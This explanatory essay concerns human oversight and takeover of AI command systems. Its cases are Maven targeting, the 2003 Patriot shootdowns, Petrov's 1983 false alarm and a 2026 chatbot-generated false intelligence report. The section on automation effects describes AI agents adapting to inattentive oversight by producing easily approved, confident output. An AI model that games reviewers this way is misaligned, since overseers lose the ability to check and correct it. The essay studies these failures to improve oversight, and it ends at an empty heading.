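# Human takeover of AI command systems: what operators need to see, and what should trigger a stop

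## What it takes to take control back from an AI command system

An AI command system is software that assesses a situation and proposes or issues orders to people, weapons, vehicles or other software. Armed forces use such systems to find and rank targets, and related software drives cars, flies aircraft and runs long chains of office tasks. Most of these systems have an operator, a person who supervises them and has the authority to stop them. To use that authority effectively, the operator must be able to see that something has gone wrong, act before the harm occurs, and then carry on with the work the software was doing. Since at least 1983, researchers have studied why people find this hard.

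### A system that proposes and a system that commands

The Maven Smart System, a US military platform that runs on Palantir software, recommends actions to people. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how people use it to order a strike. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the forces that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result on a sensor feed. Large language models also help analysts develop possible courses of action. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) classed Maven as a decision-support system that carries requests up a chain of command, where people approve them.

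The volume of work affects how closely anyone can supervise it. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quoted Pentagon officials who said that Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, and had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Probasco found that an army targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven could match one that had needed more than two thousand in Iraq, and that army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 took on that load and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

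China's "virtual commander" issues the orders itself, though only in war games. Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that researchers at a military college in Shijiazhuang had given the program supreme command in simulated campaigns involving every branch of the armed forces. They use it only inside the laboratory, because in China only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission may mobilise the military. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, the team built it because too few senior commanders were available to play their own part in simulations. The researchers could make it bold or cautious, and they capped its memory to imitate a human commander's limits. Both articles are press reports of a single paper, published in May 2024 by the developers themselves, so they are poor evidence of how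 well the program commands. The relevant point here is that nobody intervened while it commanded, in a setting where a bad order only meant rerunning the simulation.

Writers classify these systems by the human's place in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens. A human on the loop lets the system act and can override it. When humans are out of the loop, as in the Chinese war games, the system acts and nobody can step in. Not everyone uses these terms the same way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also counts people who label data or give feedback as in the loop, and laws define human control in their own terms.

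Maven's strikes have a human in the loop. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. But a human can be in the loop for one function and not for another. A person approves the strike, while software selects which objects in a video get a box, and an analyst who checks the boxes is not checking what the software passed over. Lyngaas also reported that Democrats in Congress had asked whether AI was partly at fault for a February strike that hit an Iranian elementary school. Human approval of the strike does not settle that question. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to secure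 control.

### The steps, and the time they take

To take over from a command system, an operator has to notice a sign of trouble, understand what it means, decide what to do, send the stop, confirm that the stop worked, and then run the operation. The sign of trouble, or trigger, may be an automatic alarm or a person's sense that something looks off.

Operators can fail to notice a fault or fail to understand it, and the reasons differ. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that helps to separate them. It describes oversight as a loop in which a person monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. Monitoring depends on whether the right information is available, whether the person detects it, and whether the person interprets it correctly. An operator cannot notice a fault that appears only in a log file no screen displays. A warning that does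 reach the screen can get lost among forty others, and an operator who notices it may still mistake it for a sensor glitch. The paper treats oversight as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers evidence until there is enough to justify intervening, and the expected consequences of a mistake affect how much is enough. This suggests that operators will intervene later if their organisation punishes needless stops.

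Confirming a stop should be a separate step because the command system may already have queued orders or passed them to other software. A proper stop also withdraws the system's authority over those orders. A button that turns red on the operator's console shows that the console registered the press, but it gives little evidence about whether the vehicle or remote server has stopped.

A takeover requires more than a stop, because a human must go on to do what the software was doing. Whether an emergency calls for a stop or a takeover depends on the fallback state, the condition the operation enters when the system stops. If a company switches off a hiring tool, applications pile up and nobody gets hurt, but switching off software that is directing air traffic leaves aircraft in the air on converging paths. Holding fire is safe if an air defense battery has mistaken an airliner for a missile,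 but fatal if the missile is real. Gaube and colleagues include the harm from a wrong intervention and the harm from doing nothing among the factors that determine whether an intervention is workable. Where no fallback state is safe, stopping the system creates a new danger unless a person is ready to take the controls.

All of this has to fit into the time budget: the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any longer. For a stop with a safe fallback state, the condition is

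time to notice + time to understand and decide + time to send + time to confirm ≤ time budget.

Without a safe fallback state, the left side also has to include the time until the human is running the operation competently.

In a hypothetical case, two operators each have 60 seconds to take back control and differ only in how fast they work out what is happening.

| Step | Typical operator | Slow operator |
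|---|---|---|
| Notice | 20 s | 20 s |
| Understand and decide | 25 s | 40 s |
| Send the stop | 5 s | 5 s |
| Confirm its effect | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 55 s | 70 s |
| Against a budget of 60 s | 5 s spare | 10 s late |

The typical operator's margin is smaller than it looks. If the confirmation step shows that the stop failed, the operator has 5 seconds left, which is just enough time to send the stop again but not to check it again. If the fallback state is unsafe, the operator has only those 5 seconds to take control of the operation.

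An average takeover time can hide the failures of slow operators. Suppose a takeover must finish within 60 seconds and that every step other than understanding and deciding takes 30 seconds in total. If half the people on a roster need 10 seconds to understand and decide and the other half need 40, the mean takeover time is 55 seconds, yet half of the takeovers fail because the slower group needs 70. Designers therefore need to know the share of takeovers that finish in time, which requires data on the slow end of the distribution. Researchers have measured such times for drivers of automated cars. The times for different steps are probably also correlated, because an operator who has lost track of the situation will tend to be slow both to notice a fault and to make sense of it.

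### What automation does to the operator

So far the operator's times have been fixed numbers. In practice, working alongside an automated system tends to lengthen them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays an example from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven. An army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, though he could see little of why the software had flagged them. This is a secondhand account of one man's habit, and every target he accepted may have been sound. But a log of his approvals would look the same whether or not he had examined the targets. Mitchell and colleagues describe two effects that also make people more likely to accept a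 machine's output unexamined: approval fatigue, where people who face prompt after prompt stop reading them, and anchoring, where people who see the machine's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. An operator in this state may never notice the fault, so the time budget runs out before anyone knows it has started.

The out-of-the-loop problem can affect even an operator who distrusts the machine. People doing a task by hand keep track of what is happening, which human-factors researchers call situation awareness. They gradually lose it when they watch software do the task instead, and have to rebuild it before deciding anything. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced programmers supervising AI agents (software that carries out a task in many steps with little direction) who had grown so distant from the code that they struggled to find and fix simple faults. Rebuilding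 situation awareness is one way the time an operator needs to understand a situation grows from 25 seconds to 40.

Over months and years, operators lose the skill they need to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in a 1983 article, "Ironies of Automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness decline, which leaves the operator least prepared to step in when it matters most. The machine handles the routine cases people used to practise on and leaves them the rare, hard ones. A more reliable system therefore needs fewer takeovers but may make each of them worse. In an invented example, a system fails ten times a year and the operator rescues nine of the failures, so there is one accident. If the system improves until it fails only twice a year, but the operator becomes rusty enough to rescue only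 one of the two, there is still one accident.

Mitchell and colleagues summarise their version of the argument for AI agents as "Oversight degrades the overseer." They add two points to the older argument. First, an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and the person who is supposed to check them is usually also the person who wants the job finished. Second, an agent's behaviour can adapt to inattentive oversight, whereas an autopilot in 1983 did not change its behaviour because the pilot had stopped paying attention. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and if they count a tired user's quick approvals as successes, training will favour output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and easily skimmed plans.

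The paper also answers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns a page for the reader to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and asks the user to authorise them, so the user must understand a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper argues that people need the same weakening abilities to use explanations, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. These replies are reasonable, but this is a position paper that reviews other people's findings, and much of its evidence on current AI comes from coding, essay writing and chat, some of it self-reported. It gives good grounds for expecting the effect among people who supervise command systems, but the size of the effect there is a guess.

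Several of their remedies would take up time in an emergency. For example, they suggest that users record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. If that took 10 seconds in the invented case above, the typical operator would finish 5 seconds late. Regular practice without the software adds no delay in a crisis, and neither does planting known errors in its output to see whether the operator catches them. But planting errors is a way of monitoring staff, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers can use the data for other purposes.

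### Capability and feasibility

Taking control back depends on the situation as well as the operator. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight capability, which is whether the person can act, from intervention feasibility, which is whether a suitable action is available and workable in the situation. Capability covers authority, skill, situation awareness, coordination with colleagues and willingness, since some people who have the means to stop a system will hesitate to use them. Feasibility depends on how urgent the situation is, how much effort the intervention takes, how often the operator has to repeat it, what it costs and what damage it could do.

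An operator who has 60 seconds to take control but needs 40 to understand the situation fails for lack of capability, since a quicker colleague would have managed. If the operator has only 25 seconds, the problem is feasibility. Noticing the fault and sending the stop would take all 25 seconds, so even an operator who understood the situation instantly could not confirm the result. Training or selecting operators differently would not fix this. The system or its surroundings would have to change, through an earlier alarm, a slower pace of action, or an automatic stop.

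The distinction comes from a conceptual framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar. Its developers tried it as a planning template on four cases (hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis) and found it useful for exposing gaps. In the hiring case, they saw that each of two designated overseers might leave the job to the other. They did not test whether filling in the template prevents harm. They warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI agents interact. The operator with 25 seconds illustrates their other warning, that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

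## The Patriot air-defence shootdowns of 2003

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence crews shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. People had the authority to prevent both launches. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) against these aircraft. (MANPRINT is an Army programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defence asked the laboratory to explain how Patriot crews had come to trust the system so completely.

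### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station where the crew works. When the radar detects an object, the software follows it as a track, shows it as a symbol on the crew's screen and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. An anti-radiation missile threatens the battery itself because it homes in on radar emissions.

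The Patriot software identifies hostile missiles partly by their flight profile. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the British inquiry, the software also treats a missing reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal as a sign of a hostile missile. The battery sends a coded query, which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer. If that equipment fails, the aircraft, like a missile, does not reply. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted code called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1.

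*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. Hawley's main criticism is that the mode is nearly all-or-none, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement once it has begun. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for a person to direct step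 by step. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army was confident in the system afterwards and kept using the mode.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query and got no response. The track met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and their missile struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing both men aboard.

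The Ministry of Defence summary identifies several pieces of information that could have changed the decision.

| Contrary information | Why it did not reach the crew in time |
|---|---|
| A Mode 4 reply from the Tornado | The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display |
| A Mode 1 reply | The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes |
| The wider air picture held at battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, leaving only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
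| A change in the Tornado's flight path | The crew fired before it happened |

The British board of inquiry thought the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, the codes would have made no difference. The board also thought a crew with a better view of the operation would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft even if its IFF was not working. It found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed.

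The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without its normal connections to headquarters. According to the board, the crew launched the missile themselves. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could remain in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted a second look at each target before a launch.

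In April the system reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries from the battalion's control post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure. The Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

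Accounts differ on what the software had detected. Hawley wrote in 2017 that radar interference had produced a false track and that there was no ballistic missile. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. He thinks the seeker found no missile and locked on to the F/A-18 instead, and he doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. In 2007, however, Hawley had written that the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, gave the same description in the public summary of its classified report on Patriot.

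*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, offers a way to partly reconcile these accounts. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. On this account, a real aircraft helped create the false missile track. This affects the remedy, because teaching the software to tell jets from missiles may not remove a track that corresponds to no object.

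The timing is also less certain than in the Tornado case, because neither the Defense Science Board's summary nor Hawley's narrative gives the number of seconds between the first false track and the launch. Central Command found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Its public summary did not explain the misidentification or describe the violations, according to the news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

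### Classification, trust and the missing air picture

Both shootdowns began with a misclassification. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the Tornado was misclassified because the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a fighter descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already alerted the Army to misclassifications, but the software upgrades did not fully fix them and the training did not mention them. Ding attributes this to the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, leaving most evaluation by users until Patriot's design was nearly complete, when changing it was difficult and expensive.

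But even with better classification, the Patriot system would still have needed supervision. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and about 60 Patriot batteries were in the region. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare error could kill someone, and the crews were there partly to catch such errors.

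Their training made that less likely. Hawley describes a Patriot culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The British board called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained". Both can be correct, since the crew may have met a standard that put little weight on identifying false alarms.

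Still, trust does not fully explain the Tornado shootdown. The crew checked the classification, and the IFF query gave the same result as a real missile would have. Sceptical operators would have seen the same symbol on the same course, but their scepticism could have helped by making them wait, especially if someone had told them about the errors found in testing. Ding doubts that experience would have reduced the risk much, because even an expert would have had little time and information with which to overrule the software. That seems right for information the crew could not obtain, but waiting for the track to change required no new information.

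The lack of a wider air picture accounts for more of the Tornado case. One battery was missing radio equipment, but the Defense Science Board found a broader problem. Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not have the communication links or the ability to match one another's tracks that planners tended to assume, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

In the F/A-18 case, however, a battalion headquarters was involved and two batteries made the same identification. If interference between their radars had created the track, the same fault also produced their agreement, so the agreement could not confirm the identification. Connecting more Patriots would have spread the error to more screens. The crew needed independent evidence to expose it, such as a track from a different kind of radar or information from a controller who knew where friendly aircraft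 were flying.

None of the three explanations fully accounts for the order that launched the missile at the F/A-18. Even a director who distrusted the track could have put the launchers on ready as a precaution, without realising that this would launch a missile.

### Why the veto did not work

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, distinguish having a person at the controls from "positive human control". They reserve that term for firing decisions that result from conscious problem solving and not from automation bias. By that definition, the operator needs both the right to veto and a basis for using it.

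The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have declined to fire, but everything they could see supported firing. To find a reason not to, they would have had to doubt the classification and send a question through the neighbouring battery to headquarters. Someone there would have had to identify the aircraft and send back an answer, all within about a minute. No one has published an estimate of how long that exchange would have taken. Without an answer, the crew could still have held fire, but they would have risked being hit by a real missile.

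The F/A-18 shootdown involved a different failure. Putting the launchers on standby was supposed to create a pause in which someone could veto the shot, but the command to return them to ready both ended the pause and authorised the launch. The tactical director did not know he was ordering a launch, so he could hardly have vetoed it. A prompt warning him that the command would launch a missile would have addressed this confusion more directly than another reminder to be vigilant.

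The director could still have aborted the missile in flight. The Army's board recommended a formal reprimand because he had not done so, and found that the evidence after the launch justified terminating the engagement. Hawley called this hindsight bias. The board may have been right that the evidence was available, but that does not show that the director could have realised his order had fired a missile, recognised that the target was false and sent the abort before impact.

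Hawley and colleagues call the broader problem a Catch-22. Designers automate a task because they expect the machine to do it better than a person, then keep a person to recognise when the machine is wrong. An operator who lacks the time, expertise or information to make that judgement has a formal veto, but in practice the system decides.

### The cost of waiting

Slower engagement can also kill people. The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of them caused damage or casualties. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one. It accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. Hawley agrees, and warns that operators who insist on checking too much during a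 mass attack could be overwhelmed.

The response to the F/A-18 shootdown shows how dangerous a blanket restriction could be. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. In Hawley's view, the decision removed Patriot from combat. Patriot faced no more ballistic missiles during the war, so it is unknown whether the defended forces would have survived the delay.

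This is a strong objection to requiring fresh approval for every shot, but several remedies would not slow an engagement. Commanders could load the right IFF codes, repair the equipment and give returning aircraft safe corridors before any missile appeared. Narrower classification criteria would take no extra time either, though they could miss a weapon that planners had not expected. The risks in Iraq also favoured more caution than the Army had shown, since friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1, according to the Defense Science Board. The Board expected future wars to be harder, with Patriot defending against aircraft and missiles at the same time.

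### What the military changed

The Board recommended giving operators more control over major system actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to improve the shared air picture and fix Mode 4, which had already performed poorly in many exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Its full report, as Hawley quotes it, called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley's team recommended redefining the operators' role and developing more expert crews.

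The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off. He also asked for a Tornado cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was implementing the recommendations.

The US Army developed a software upgrade to address many of the problems the war had exposed. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had added oversight to engagement decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors taught crews to question the system's classifications, and the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots.

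Hawley did not think that these changes had solved the problem. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved people out of the control station before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred during tests of software upgrades, particularly when crews faced unfamiliar situations outside the script. Hawley is not a neutral judge, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and it ignored him. After more than 35 years with Patriot and similar systems, he was also no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be, and he said that reliable human supervision of a complex automated system was, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation".

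## Two false warnings stopped by people: 1983 and 2026

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw nothing that contradicted the warning on its screen. In 1983 a Soviet officer rejected a false warning of nuclear attack that looked just as definite. In 2026, according to CNN, US officials called off an armed boarding of a Chinese ship after rereading the intelligence behind the operation.

### Petrov and the five missiles

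Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow. The bunker received data from Oko, a new network of satellites that watched US missile fields for launches, and its staff had to validate any warning. An alarm sounded, and the system reported one launch, then four more.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstruct the probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite on watch detected launches by the infrared light of rocket exhaust. At that moment the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were aligned, and high clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the sensor. As different clouds caught the light, the system counted more launches. Forden and colleagues call this a guess, though it fits the changes the Soviet Union later made to the system.

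Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. i24NEWS reports that his superiors were already preparing to retaliate while he insisted that the warning was a malfunction. Petrov's later account suggests that the General Staff were calling him for more information, so Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent them the warnings automatically. If so, he was advising people who had received the same warnings, and they might have held back without him. It is also unclear who had the authority to launch. The popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war may be true, but the evidence does not establish it.

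Petrov and later writers give three reasons for his doubt, and the best supported is the number of missiles. He understood that the United States would only start a war with a massive attack, and Andrei (2010) quotes him as saying that people "don't start it with only five missiles." This was an assumption about American plans, and it would have been wrong if the United States had launched a small strike to kill the Soviet leadership before the main attack.

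The lack of radar confirmation is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because Soviet ground radars could not see beyond the horizon. Forden and colleagues put the radars' warning time at up to 15 minutes, which the satellites were meant to extend to perhaps 30. The radars would therefore also have shown nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack.

Petrov also had reason to distrust Oko. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the Soviet Union had put it into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, and Petrov spent most of his working time fine-tuning its software. He therefore probably knew its weaknesses better than most officers on that shift.

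He gave his reasons in interviews years later, when he knew the alarm had been false, and hindsight may have made them clearer than they were at the time. He also spoke of a "funny feeling in my gut", and Arab News quotes him telling the BBC that he "had all the data" to suggest an attack was under way.

### How much a clue is worth

A clue exposes a false warning only if it is more likely to appear when the warning is false than when it is true. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which updates the odds that the warning is false:

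odds after the clue = odds before × (probability of the clue if the warning is false ÷ probability of the clue if it is true)

The table applies this to Petrov's position with invented numbers.

| Clue | Probability if the alarm is false | Probability if the attack is real | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only five missiles | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| No radar contact in the first minutes | 100% | 100% | 1 |
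| No radar contact after 20 minutes | 100% | 5% | 20 |

Suppose an officer who knows Oko's faults initially thinks a false alarm is twice as likely as an attack. Seeing only five missiles raises the odds of a false alarm to 20 to 1. The empty radar screens add nothing at first, but after 20 minutes they raise the odds to 400 to 1. By then, if the attack were real, about 10 of the 30 minutes would remain.

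An officer who trusts the system might start with odds of 20 to 1 that the attack is real. After seeing the same clue of five missiles, he would still think an attack was twice as likely as a false alarm. The two officers saw the same screen but reached opposite conclusions because they started with different expectations about how often the machine is wrong.

The Soviet Union later reduced its dependence on such expectations. Forden and colleagues report that from 1984 it apparently kept a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic. Its viewing angle was so different from that of the satellite it backed up that sunlight could not dazzle both at once. A second satellite that detected no launch would have given Petrov independent evidence, meaning information that had not passed through the system he was checking, without the wait for the radars.

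### Independent evidence that people had and did not use

In June 1980, American crews acted on a false warning despite having evidence against it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events from declassified documents. On 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. A faulty 47-cent chip was inserting the digit 2 into messages from NORAD, the command that analysed the warning data for the other centres. Strategic Air Command also received data directly from the satellites and radars that watched for submarine launches, and they had detected nothing.

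About two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD gave the all clear a minute later, but the alert lasted 33 minutes, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. At one point a display showed 220 missiles as already landed.

NORAD then put its computers back into the same configuration to reproduce the fault. On 6 June the false readings returned, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. According to the article, the problem was procedures that assumed the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, and checklists that gave operators no option to distrust the display. But starting the engines was reversible, and nobody came close to launching a missile.

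On 6 June the screen showed 2,000 missiles, about what an officer would expect from a full attack, so Petrov's reasoning would not have helped them. The direct sensor data could expose the error. Petrov had no second sensor to check in time, but the number on his screen looked wrong.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. In September, CNN revealed that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

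Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it and halted the boarding.

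CNN's account relies entirely on unnamed sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. Many outlets repeated CNN's story, but their reports are not independent confirmation.

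The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a defense official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports and said the department was committed to rigorously verifying intelligence. The official's response neither confirms nor denies the story.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the components or misread an ambiguous item, such as industrial equipment that also has nuclear uses. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial or government chatbot, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding, or whether the analyst knew about the mistake.

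The retellings even disagree about who combined the public and classified material. Schuler and Ynetnews write that the chatbot did, whereas The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed it the mixture. An analyst who had chosen the documents could have shown them to a colleague, but if the chatbot had retrieved them, the analyst may not have known which ones it used.

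As Keating points out, no outsider knows how officials found the error. This is the most useful missing fact. If every boarding gets a review of the underlying intelligence, the review worked, though late, but if one officer just happened to ask a question, the next false report may get through.

### What the standard format hid

According to Ynetnews, military decision-makers are used to treating reports in this format as reliable. That habit probably made sense when a finished report was a sign that a trained analyst had spent time on the evidence. Once AI can put any claim into the same format in seconds, a false report looks as finished as a true one, so the format is almost no evidence that a report is true.

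There were bad intelligence analysts before chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that they never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of its sources.

The mixture of sources may also have misled readers, because a report that draws on both intercepts and public records seems to have two kinds of evidence behind it. If neither mentioned nuclear components and the chatbot inferred them from the combination, the chatbot was the claim's only source. The two Patriot batteries that misidentified the F/A-18 may likewise have shared one source of error.

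The claim about the ship's cargo was plausible enough for the military to send up aircraft, whereas the report of five missiles had looked wrong to Petrov. To find the error, somebody had to go back to the manifest and the intercepts and read them without relying on the chatbot's conclusion.

### Labels that show where a claim came from

A provenance label records where a claim came from and what people or machines have done to it since. US intelligence officials saw the need for such records well before the ship incident. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across 18 agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of public information. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said analysts had to be able to mark "with absolute certainty" where information came from. But CNN's sources said that in 2026 the military and intelligence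 agencies still had no single standard for verifying AI output.

The label below is an illustration for the ship report. The machine's steps follow CNN's account, and the other entries are invented.

| What the label records | Entry | What a reader could do |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | Inferred by a chatbot; no document names the components | Ask which manifest line or intercept supports the inference |
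| Steps a machine performed | Combined the sources, identified the cargo, formatted the report | Have an analyst identify the cargo without the chatbot |
| What is unverified | The identity of the cargo | Check it before aircraft take off |
| Age of each source | Manifest three weeks old, intercepts two days old | Look for a newer manifest |

The label should include the source's age because of the February 2026 strike on the Iranian school. Air Force Times, citing CNN, reported that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. A date on the label might have prompted someone to look for newer information.

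But a label helps only if it reaches the people who make the decision. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators of the school strike found two main failures: someone had missed an intelligence analyst's warning note, and the military's systems did not communicate with each other. Labels therefore need to stay attached to a claim when someone copies it into a target list or a briefing slide.

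Software that logs each query and retrieved document would give better evidence for the label than the chatbot, which should not write its own because a language model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its answer. The label should also apply to individual claims, because an officer who reads "no person has checked the cargo" knows what to do next. Readers will learn to ignore "prepared with AI" if most reports soon carry it.

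Filling in labels and following them up take time, and several intelligence officials told CNN that AI was adding to pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. An agency that wants the labels to work would have to accept fewer reports or require a full check only for claims that could lead to the use of force.

### Two successes are a selected sample

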